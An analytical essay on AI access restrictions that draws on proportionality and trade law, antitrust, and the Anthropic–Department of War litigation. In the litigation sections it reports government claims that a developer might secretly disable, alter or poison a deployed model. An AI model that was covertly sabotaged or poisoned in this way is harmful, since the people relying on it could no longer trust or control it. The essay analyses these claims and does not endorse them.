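AISI compares release dates directly to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap was four or five months on short, specialised tasks and wider in simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps. AISI had fewer of these network tests and gave them less weight. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. The Chinese model's weights became available in November, five months after the closed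 model was released.

The delay differs for other abilities. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on general tests in early December. None of these figures applies to biology, where specialised models and laboratory skills also matter.

The classifier example shows that a restriction can lose most of its value when such a delay ends. Suppose the million sessions are one month's use, and only 20 per cent of blocked attackers find a good substitute during the first six months. The classifier prevents 15.2 attempts a month and breaks even at about $6,600 per attempt. Then a comparable open-weight model appears, and 90 per cent of blocked attackers switch. The classifier now prevents 1.9 attempts a month and breaks even at about $53,000 per attempt, while harmless users lose as much time as before.

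Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Anthropic's Mythos model pointless. That would be true only if a few months' delay had no value. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, make the same case. They report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. But Anthropic was defending its own policy, and a vulnerability remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Whether the restriction was worthwhile therefore depends largely on what defenders do during the delay.

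A restriction may protect for longer than the gap suggests if attackers lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves. Cost is unlikely to stop many of them. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with a closed model, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The protection may also end early if someone steals the weights or a rival company sells a similar model with weaker safeguards. Each more capable closed model starts a new delay before open-weight models catch up. A developer can therefore have good reason to restrict its latest model while lifting the same limits on an older one.

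### When evidence may come too late

Asking for evidence of marginal risk has a drawback when the harm is rare and irreversible, because clear evidence would come only after the harm had happened. If an AI system creates a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one. That record would be reassuring, but it would be very weak evidence that the risk is low.

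An unnecessary restriction is also easier to correct than the release of a dangerous model. A developer can lift a restriction later, but it can't recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks. It also has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks.

Even a small reduction in the chance of a disaster can be worth a lot. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a restriction that lowers its annual probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 prevents an expected $50 million in losses a year. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, especially in biology.

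But the same argument can support almost any restriction, because no study can prove that a model will never contribute to a disaster, and anyone can make the calculation favour a ban by assuming a large enough disaster. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a restriction slows the development of a vaccine. A company that profits from the restriction would have little reason to resolve the uncertainty, particularly when it holds most of the evidence.

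A reasonable compromise is to allow precautionary limits but make them provisional, as some legal systems already do. Such a limit needs an end date, after which it lapses unless someone makes the case for it again. It also needs a research plan that specifies the uncertainty, the study that would reduce it and the results that would justify extending or lifting the limit. Someone other than the developer should be able to see the data. Hong and colleagues likewise concluded that biosecurity policy should adapt to continued testing instead of relying on a single judgement about current models.

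The study has to be large enough to give a clear answer. A trial would need roughly 900 to 1,000 people, about six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success at the rates they saw. That would be expensive, and the models might be out of date before the results arrived. Smaller trials of single tasks, which more people complete, would give quicker answers. A cybersecurity limit could be reviewed on the timescale of the open-weight gap, after about four months or as soon as a comparable model can be downloaded.

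## When is a restriction broader than the risk justifies?

A restriction can reduce a real risk and still be broader than that risk justifies. It may block thousands of harmless people for each dangerous one, or shut out one company but not its equally risky competitors. Judges have heard complaints about restrictions like these for decades, in cases about banks, fruit and engineers' fees. Few of the rules they applied bind an AI developer directly, but the questions they asked are useful for judging a developer's restrictions.

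### One Iranian bank

Proportionality requires a restriction to pass four tests, which British judges usually apply in order. They ask whether the aim is legitimate and important enough to justify limiting someone's rights, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, and whether a less intrusive measure would have worked nearly as well. Finally, they weigh the harm to the people affected against what the measure contributes to the aim. That contribution may be very small even when the aim is vital.

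The classifier in the earlier example blocked about 20,000 harmless sessions to stop 19 malicious ones. If the developer could use a filter that stopped the same 19 and blocked only 2,000 harmless sessions, the original classifier would fail the third step, even if it prevented enough harm to pass the fourth.

Lord Reed set out the four steps in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), and British courts have used his wording ever since, although he was outvoted on the result. In October 2009 the Treasury had ordered Britain's whole financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian commercial bank. The Treasury feared that customers would use the bank to pay for parts for Iran's nuclear programme. The order effectively shut down the bank's operations, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013).

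Bank Mellat lost in two lower courts but won in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. The judges accepted that stopping nuclear proliferation was important enough to justify a restriction. The problem, according to InsureReinsure (2013), was that the order did not explain or justify singling out Bank Mellat. Lord Sumption reasoned for the majority that a customer might secretly misuse any international bank, and that a buyer of nuclear parts could move its account to another Iranian bank that was still allowed to trade in London. The majority therefore found the choice of one bank arbitrary and the damage to it out of proportion to the order's likely benefit.

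The dissenters thought judges should give ministers more latitude on national security. Bank Mellat had provided services to organisations linked to the nuclear programme, so the Treasury had some reason to start with that bank, and closing one channel might hinder the programme even if others stayed open. This is a serious argument, because governments often have to tackle a problem in stages. It is most convincing when the first target is more dangerous than the rest, but the majority did not think the Treasury had shown this was true of Bank Mellat.

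The court also ruled, by six to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before acting. The dissenters replied that the bank could go to court afterwards. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013) records their view that consultation would have been good administration but that judges should not rewrite a scheme Parliament had designed.

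Some of the government's evidence was secret. The trial judge heard it in a closed session but, as UKSC Blog notes, did not say that it had decided the question of proportionality. The Supreme Court also held a closed hearing, then said it had learned nothing there that affected its decision. Showing secret evidence to a judge is slow and unfair to the excluded party, but it is better than asking everyone to assume the evidence is good.

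Winning an argument about unequal treatment does not always help the person who makes it. In November 2011, before the Supreme Court ruled, the Treasury cut off every Iranian bank, which removed the inequality by making the restriction broader.

### Japan's apples

World trade law imposes similar conditions on governments that keep out foreign goods. Under Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country may break the usual trade rules when necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. But it must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries in the same position or amounts to a disguised restriction on trade. A separate exception covers national security.

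A measure can be necessary for health and still break the second rule. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres breed mosquitoes that carry dengue and give off toxic smoke when they burn. In 2007 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted the health argument but ruled against Brazil because the ban exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc, even though mosquitoes breed just as well in tyres from those countries.

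Governments may choose how much safety they want. When France banned asbestos, Canada proposed "controlled use" as a less restrictive alternative. The WTO's Appellate Body sided with France in 2001, because France had decided to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease and controlled use would have left some of the risk.

A separate treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), has stricter rules for measures against pests, diseases and contaminated food. A government must base them on a risk assessment and may not maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence. It also may not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires. To win on that last point, a complaining country must identify an alternative that is feasible, equally protective and significantly less restrictive.

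When there is too little evidence for a proper risk assessment, the SPS Agreement lets a government act provisionally on whatever information it has. The government must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Japan broke these rules when it restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It admitted apples only from approved orchards in Washington and Oregon, each of which needed a 500-metre disease-free buffer zone and three inspections a year. Packers also had to disinfect the fruit with chlorine.

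The United States challenged Japan's restrictions on its apples, arguing that ripe, healthy-looking apples do not spread fire blight. For such an apple to start an outbreak, it would have to carry the bacteria, which would have to survive storage and shipping and then get from the discarded fruit to a living tree. Japan argued that exporters might ship infected apples by mistake. In 2003 a WTO panel considered that possibility but found too little evidence that the bacteria would reach a tree even from infected fruit. It judged the restrictions clearly disproportionate to the risk, and the Appellate Body upheld its ruling that Japan lacked sufficient scientific evidence for them.

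Japan also said its measures were provisional. The Appellate Body rejected this because scientists had been studying fire blight for about two centuries. A government cannot call a measure provisional merely because some uncertainty remains after plenty of research. A limit on AI help with biology would have a better claim to being provisional, since the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to be conclusive.

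Japan's risk assessment was also defective because it covered fire blight on many kinds of plants and included too little about apples. Japan also failed to properly consider what other measures might work. A developer makes the same mistake when it cites a general finding that AI increases biological risk to justify blocking one model from answering questions about plant viruses.

Japan relaxed its rules in 2004, reducing the buffer zone to 10 metres, but another panel rejected the new rules in 2005 and the two countries settled. The evidence about the risk was enough for the WTO to rule against Japan, so it never had to decide whether Japan's real aim was to protect its apple growers.

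### When competitors agree to be safe

American courts are much more reluctant to accept safety as a reason for companies to limit competition with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing prices. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that this was no defence, even if competition sometimes did endanger the public. Judges could consider whether an agreement helped or harmed competition, but Congress had already decided that competition was desirable. An exception for dangerous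 goods and services would practically repeal the law, so the engineers would have to ask Congress for one.

Competitors may still work together on safety standards if the process is fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association was deciding whether its electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring. Makers of steel conduit said the plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire, and they packed the association's meeting with 230 new members to vote it down. The Supreme Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law, even if the concern about fumes was sincere.

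These precedents now matter to AI companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development together and put more effort into safety. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). According to the lawsuit, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the day his essay appeared. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable than competition would have made them.

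The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not need to wait for one, and its policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say this sequence proves that the companies knew about the antitrust risk and went ahead anyway.

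The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object only to an agreement between competitors. If the court finds that they made one, the engineers' case suggests that a sincere fear of AI would not excuse it.

An agreement may be hard to prove, though. Executives who publicly support the same idea may not have promised each other anything, and companies can work together on safety methods without agreeing to delay their products. The companies did not immediately respond to Huamani's request for comment. Altman's statement suggests that OpenAI considers its safety work lawful without an exemption. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

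Anthropic's plans illustrate how hard it is to infer a motive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the company's October stock-market filing to mean that it would host embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies did, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. A company could set that condition honestly, because it fears losing to less careful competitors, or selfishly, as a cartel member would, because cutting output alone gives customers to its rivals.

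Congress could settle the question by granting an exemption, but Republican senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. A slowdown differs from most access restrictions because it withholds better models from everyone. But section 1 could also apply if AI companies agreed on which customers to refuse.

### Where the law binds and where it doesn't

A company acting alone can usually choose its customers. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), with an exception for companies trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Contracts and anti-discrimination laws impose further limits, but an AI developer that refuses a customer does not normally have to show that the refusal was proportionate.

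| Rule | Who must follow it | Application to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality in British human rights law | Public authorities that limit protected rights | Binds a British ministry that cuts off a company, but not a developer choosing its customers |
| GATT Article XX | Governments in the WTO | Covers goods such as computer chips; a parallel treaty has similar wording for services |
| SPS Agreement | Governments in the WTO | An analogy only, because it covers pests, diseases and food safety |
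| Sherman Act, section 1 | Companies whose agreements affect US trade | Binds AI developers directly |

Trade law has practical limits even where it applies. Only governments can bring a WTO case, so a blocked company has to persuade its own government to complain. In 2019, the Appellate Body lost the members it needed to hear cases, which let losing governments stall by appealing.

American courts do not apply proportionality to every government restriction either, and a measure can be reasonable without being the narrowest one available. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation of Claude as a "supply chain risk" in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, holding that the Secretary of Defense had acted reasonably (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

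Some laws require private companies to explain their decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to hear the user's complaint. It is less clear how far these requirements apply to chatbots.

### Practical tests for AI

For most decisions by AI developers, then, the legal rules are only a source of good questions, such as whether a narrower restriction would work. A developer that blocks a whole subject should be able to explain why it could not instead block a few kinds of request, verify users or limit the number of queries. Critics should also explain how their alternatives would work. Someone who proposes identity checks, for example, should explain how the checks would stop an attacker with a stolen account, just as Canada had to show that controlled use of asbestos would be safe enough.

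Restrictions should treat similar cases alike. If two models do equally well on the same hazardous tasks and have equally strong safeguards, a government that restricts only one of them should name a difference that affects the risk. The same goes for a developer that admits one security firm to a trusted access scheme and refuses another. A record of leaking exploits would be a good reason to refuse a firm, but competing with the developer would not be, unless it made misuse more likely. Brazil's exemption for its trading partners lacked this kind of justification because it was unrelated to health.

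Applicants can check whether a developer has treated them equally only if it publishes its criteria. The developer can withhold details that would help attackers, such as the exact phrases that trigger a classifier. Stating which qualifications and security measures a trusted user needs would give away much less. The June 2026 executive order does not define "trusted partners", so applicants could not use it to check for equal treatment.

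A 1998 WTO ruling on shrimp imports is a useful guide to fair procedure. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim, but objected that countries got no formal chance to answer the case against them, no written reasons for a refusal and no way to appeal.

An AI user who loses access should get all of these, preferably with the appeal decided by someone who didn't make the original decision. The appeal should also be quick, because open-weight models could catch up before a six-month appeal over a cybersecurity limit ends. In an emergency, a developer may have to block access before explaining why, but it should still explain.

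Precautionary limits need an end date, and other restrictions can usefully have one too. Under the law that the Treasury used against Bank Mellat, each direction lapses after a year unless the Treasury issues a new one.

Officials in a hurry often write broad rules and explain them badly, so a restriction that fails one of these tests was not necessarily written in bad faith. A restriction that passes all of them may still not work.

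### Access tiers matched to capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* offers a different idea of proportionality, in which access should narrow as a system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more dangerous if misused. The first tier is for learning, and anyone could use or download its systems anonymously. The second tier, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third tier is for the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, and their activity would be recorded.

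A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would decide the tier:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>)

This rule is simple and cautious, but it can be too broad. An assistant that manages someone's email and books their travel for weeks without asking permission at each step might rate only a 2 for capability, but the proposal would put it in the third tier because it is offered for autonomous operation. Ordinary people would lose access to it, even if a spending limit and a confirmation before each purchase would deal with most of the danger.

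The proposal also caps how widely anyone may share a system. If *X* is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for unrestricted downloads, the limit is:

*X* ≤ *B*(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*)

In the formula, the limit *B* never rises as capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*) or the possible consequences in the field (*D*) increase, and never falls as demonstrated safety (*S*) improves. The formula omits marginal risk and the benefits of access, so two equally dangerous models would get the same limit even if one had no substitute and the other had a free equivalent online. A court applying proportionality would treat them differently, because restricting the second achieves much less.

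The tiers do better on equal treatment, because an independent body would apply the same published criteria to every developer. The regulator could provisionally place a system in a higher tier until its developer showed that it was safe. This resembles the SPS Agreement's rule for provisional measures, except that the developer, rather than the government, would have to find the missing evidence. The cost of doing so would burden small companies most.

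The proposal acknowledges that restricting the most capable systems would concentrate power in fewer hands, and relies on a broad second tier to limit this. It gives users the regulator excludes no way to appeal and sets no date for a system's tier to expire, though both would be easy to add. A model that belongs in the third tier at release may have free equivalents within months, but a regulator that isn't required to review the tier could leave it there for years.

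## How can a false safety reason be exposed?

Officials and executives rarely admit to a hidden reason for a decision, so outsiders have to infer it from how the decision was made. American judges have long done this in cases about discrimination and government agencies, and much of their method comes from two Supreme Court rulings.

### A zoning refusal and a census question

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a non-profit developer wanted to build 190 racially integrated homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a suburb of Chicago. Only 27 of the suburb's 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the land, saying that neighbours had relied on the existing single-family zoning and that it allowed denser housing only as a buffer next to commercial or industrial land.

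The Supreme Court held that the refusal was not unconstitutional merely because it affected one race more than another. The developer had to prove that discrimination was a motivating factor, though not that it was the only one. Judges could look for evidence in the decision's effects, its historical background, the events leading up to it, any departures from the village's usual procedures or criteria, and what officials said at the time. A sudden zoning change after the village learned of the project would have been suspicious. But the land had been zoned for single-family homes since 1959 and the village had followed its usual procedure, so the developer lost its constitutional claim.

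The government lost *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, without mentioning voting rights. His staff then looked for another department to request it. The Justice Department eventually did, but refused to meet census officials who thought they had a better way to supply the data.

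Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-to-four majority that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". A different majority, also including Roberts, held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support asking the question, so Ross's decision failed only because his explanation was false. Roberts also accepted that officials may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. He feared that opponents of every future policy would look for hidden motives.

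### Five signs and their innocent explanations

These rulings and later ones suggest five signs of pretext:

| Sign | Why it suggests pretext | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons change | Someone who acted for a real reason shouldn't need to replace it | New evidence, or a lawyer dropping a weak argument |
| Conduct contradicts the stated fear | People usually avoid what they believe is dangerous | Different officials made the two decisions |
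| Officials depart from normal procedure | The usual checks might have stopped the decision | An emergency |
| Someone makes a revealing statement | The decision-maker has named another reason | Bluster, or a remark by someone who had no say |
| Evidence is missing | The decision may have come before the reasons | The evidence is secret, or the danger is new |

The signs are harder to find in a company's decisions, because companies don't usually have to compile a public record of their reasons. Contradictory conduct is often the easiest sign to spot. For example, a developer might say a model is too dangerous for small firms but sell it to any large firm without further checks. Such unequal treatment can make a restriction unjustified, as in the Bank Mellat case, and can also be a clue to the motive. A critic who demands that everyone else release their models but keeps a comparable one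 closed deserves the same suspicion.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, a federal judge found all five signs in the government's treatment of Anthropic. The dispute began over a contract with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side contested.

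American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target by itself. The department nevertheless gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

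That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would let him exclude its products from military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

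The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* explains that the department issued it under two laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

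The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael argued that nobody can fully inspect an AI model and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that the company had destroyed trust by criticising the department in the press. Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

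This argument is partly reasonable. Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some requests, and an army needs to know that its tools will work. That would justify buying from someone else, but it does not show that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

Each side was restricting the other in the name of safety and accused the other of bad faith. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations, while Michael, in his memo, accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity. Publicity was probably not Anthropic's main reason, because its two restrictions predated the quarrel and keeping them put a large contract at risk. It may well have gained a reputation for principle, however.

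### Judge Lin's rulings

Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the measures while the case continued. She wrote that the record "strongly suggests" the reasons for the designation were pretextual and the real motive was unlawful retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) quotes her observation that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

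An injunction of this kind requires only that a party is likely to win. Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, after the government had produced its records, and again found that the government's reasons appeared pretextual.

The government's account of the danger changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later said that access to installed models was not the department's "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead poison a future version.

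Officials also behaved as if they did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work. The government itself argued that the risk of secret changes would exist regardless of its contractual rights, so it is hard to explain this behavior by saying that the department was willing to trust Anthropic if it signed the contract.

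The department had skipped important steps. The law required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. He asserted that they were not, without discussing any alternatives. The department's rules called for its intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote one instead. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the result.

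The most revealing statements were in the decisions themselves. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The record contained no explanation of how Anthropic could tamper with an installed model or why the department's tests would miss a hidden flaw in a new one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It had documented no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic before the dispute.

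Lin then considered whether the government would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it *would* have made the same decision, not just that it *could* have. The government said the refusal alone was enough. Lin disagreed, because the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years and raised the alleged risk only after the dispute became public.

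This part of the ruling is debatable. Hegseth first threatened the designation at a meeting two days before Amodei's statement, as the penalty for refusing the contract term. The threat looks at least as much like a bargaining tactic as punishment for speech, although newspapers had been covering the dispute since January. He could have had either motive without really fearing sabotage.

Anthropic won on free speech, due process and the legality of the designation. The government defeated a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. The department remained free to stop buying Claude.

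The government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the other court ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too.

### The other court

The government won the second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, passed in 2018. The decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), rested largely on a difference in wording between the two laws. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

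Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this definition does not require a bad motive. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had found such incidents less persuasive, noting that one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

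The two courts disagreed about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) notes that the majority gave the department "more deference" because the case involved national security. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling gives the government too much power over its suppliers.

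Bot Mutiny reports that the majority also accepted Hegseth's "clean break" with Anthropic because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. The majority held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since the department later let Anthropic respond and still refused to change its decision. Lin had concluded that the lack of notice was harmful, because an earlier hearing could have corrected the department's mistaken belief that Anthropic had access to installed models.

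The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. It did not find that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, because its reading of the 2018 law did not require that finding. If refusing to allow some uses is itself a security risk, the department's objection to Anthropic's terms is nearly the same as its official reason, which leaves little room for pretext. A decision that would look dishonest under a narrow definition of danger can therefore be defensible under a broad one.

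Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Any company that replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Congress might also intervene. In July, *Dispatch from Anthropic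 v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that a defence bill would forbid such designations when an American company had merely declined contract terms.

### Why TikTok lost

In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. Congress had given two reasons for the law: China might obtain personal data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and it might secretly manipulate what they saw. TikTok argued that the law violated free speech.

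The second reason was legally awkward because it concerned the content of speech. The Court did not decide whether that reason was valid. TikTok lost because the Court concluded from the record that Congress would have passed the law just to protect data. Lin applied a similar test in Anthropic's case, but thought the government had failed to show that an acceptable reason was sufficient by itself.

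The Court also deferred substantially to Congress's predictions about China. Judges defer on national security because officials usually know more about foreign threats and because a mistaken ruling could be disastrous. TikTok said there was no proof that China had used its data for spying, but the Court was willing to let Congress act before that happened. It also allowed Congress to start with TikTok even though other Chinese-owned apps collect data, citing TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control.

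A judge has more reason to defer to the government on a forecast about China than on whether Michael changed his story, because comparing two declarations takes no expertise in warfare. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on security, but said this did not require her to accept an explanation that its own records contradicted.

The government had also submitted evidence against TikTok that the company and its lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, warning of the constitutional problems with secret evidence. A court that does consider secret evidence can at least check whether it existed before the government's decision and supports the stated reason. The government could not use secrecy as an excuse in Lin's case, because it had filed its entire record publicly.

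TikTok also had a harder case to make about motive. Congress had passed the law with large majorities from both parties, after years of official concern and failed negotiations over data security, and hundreds of legislators rarely share one hidden motive. President Trump's repeated postponements of enforcement, the strongest later sign of insincerity, are weak evidence of Congress's motive because Trump had not passed the law.

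### How much a sign should change your mind

One way to weigh these signs is Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the reason is a pretext, divided by the probability of seeing it if the reason is genuine. Suppose pretext and sincerity seem equally likely, so the odds of pretext are 1 to 1. An official then changes the stated reason, which is three times as likely under pretext as under sincerity. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises them to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

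The initial estimate of pretext matters as much as the signs. A judge who presumes that officials are honest might start at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and the same two signs would then raise the estimate only to 50 per cent. Deference to officials works partly by lowering the initial estimate, so a cautious judge and a suspicious journalist can reasonably disagree about the same documents.

Signs of pretext are rarely independent, because one cause can produce several of them. A sincere official in a hurry may skip a required assessment, write a thin memo and correct the explanation later. Suppose the skipped assessment puts the odds of pretext at 3 to 1, and a thin memo is then only 1.2 times as likely under pretext as under sincerity. The memo raises the odds to 3.6 to 1, or about 78 per cent, rather than the 90 per cent we would get by treating the signs as independent. If haste fully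 explains both signs, the memo provides no further evidence of pretext.

Critics can also mislead themselves by counting the signs of pretext they find and ignoring the ones that are absent. In *Arlington Heights*, the village followed its ordinary procedure, which was evidence of sincerity and should have lowered the estimated probability of pretext. Nobody has measured how often sincere and insincere officials change their reasons, so the ratios are guesses, and the arithmetic is mainly useful for showing which guesses most affect the result.

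In Anthropic's case, the late memo, the missing assessment and the failure to discuss alternatives may all have happened because Hegseth announced the result first, so they should count for less than three independent signs would. Michael's "very close" email is harder to explain by haste. An official in a hurry might write a poor memo about a company they considered a saboteur, but would be unlikely to offer that company a contract two days later.

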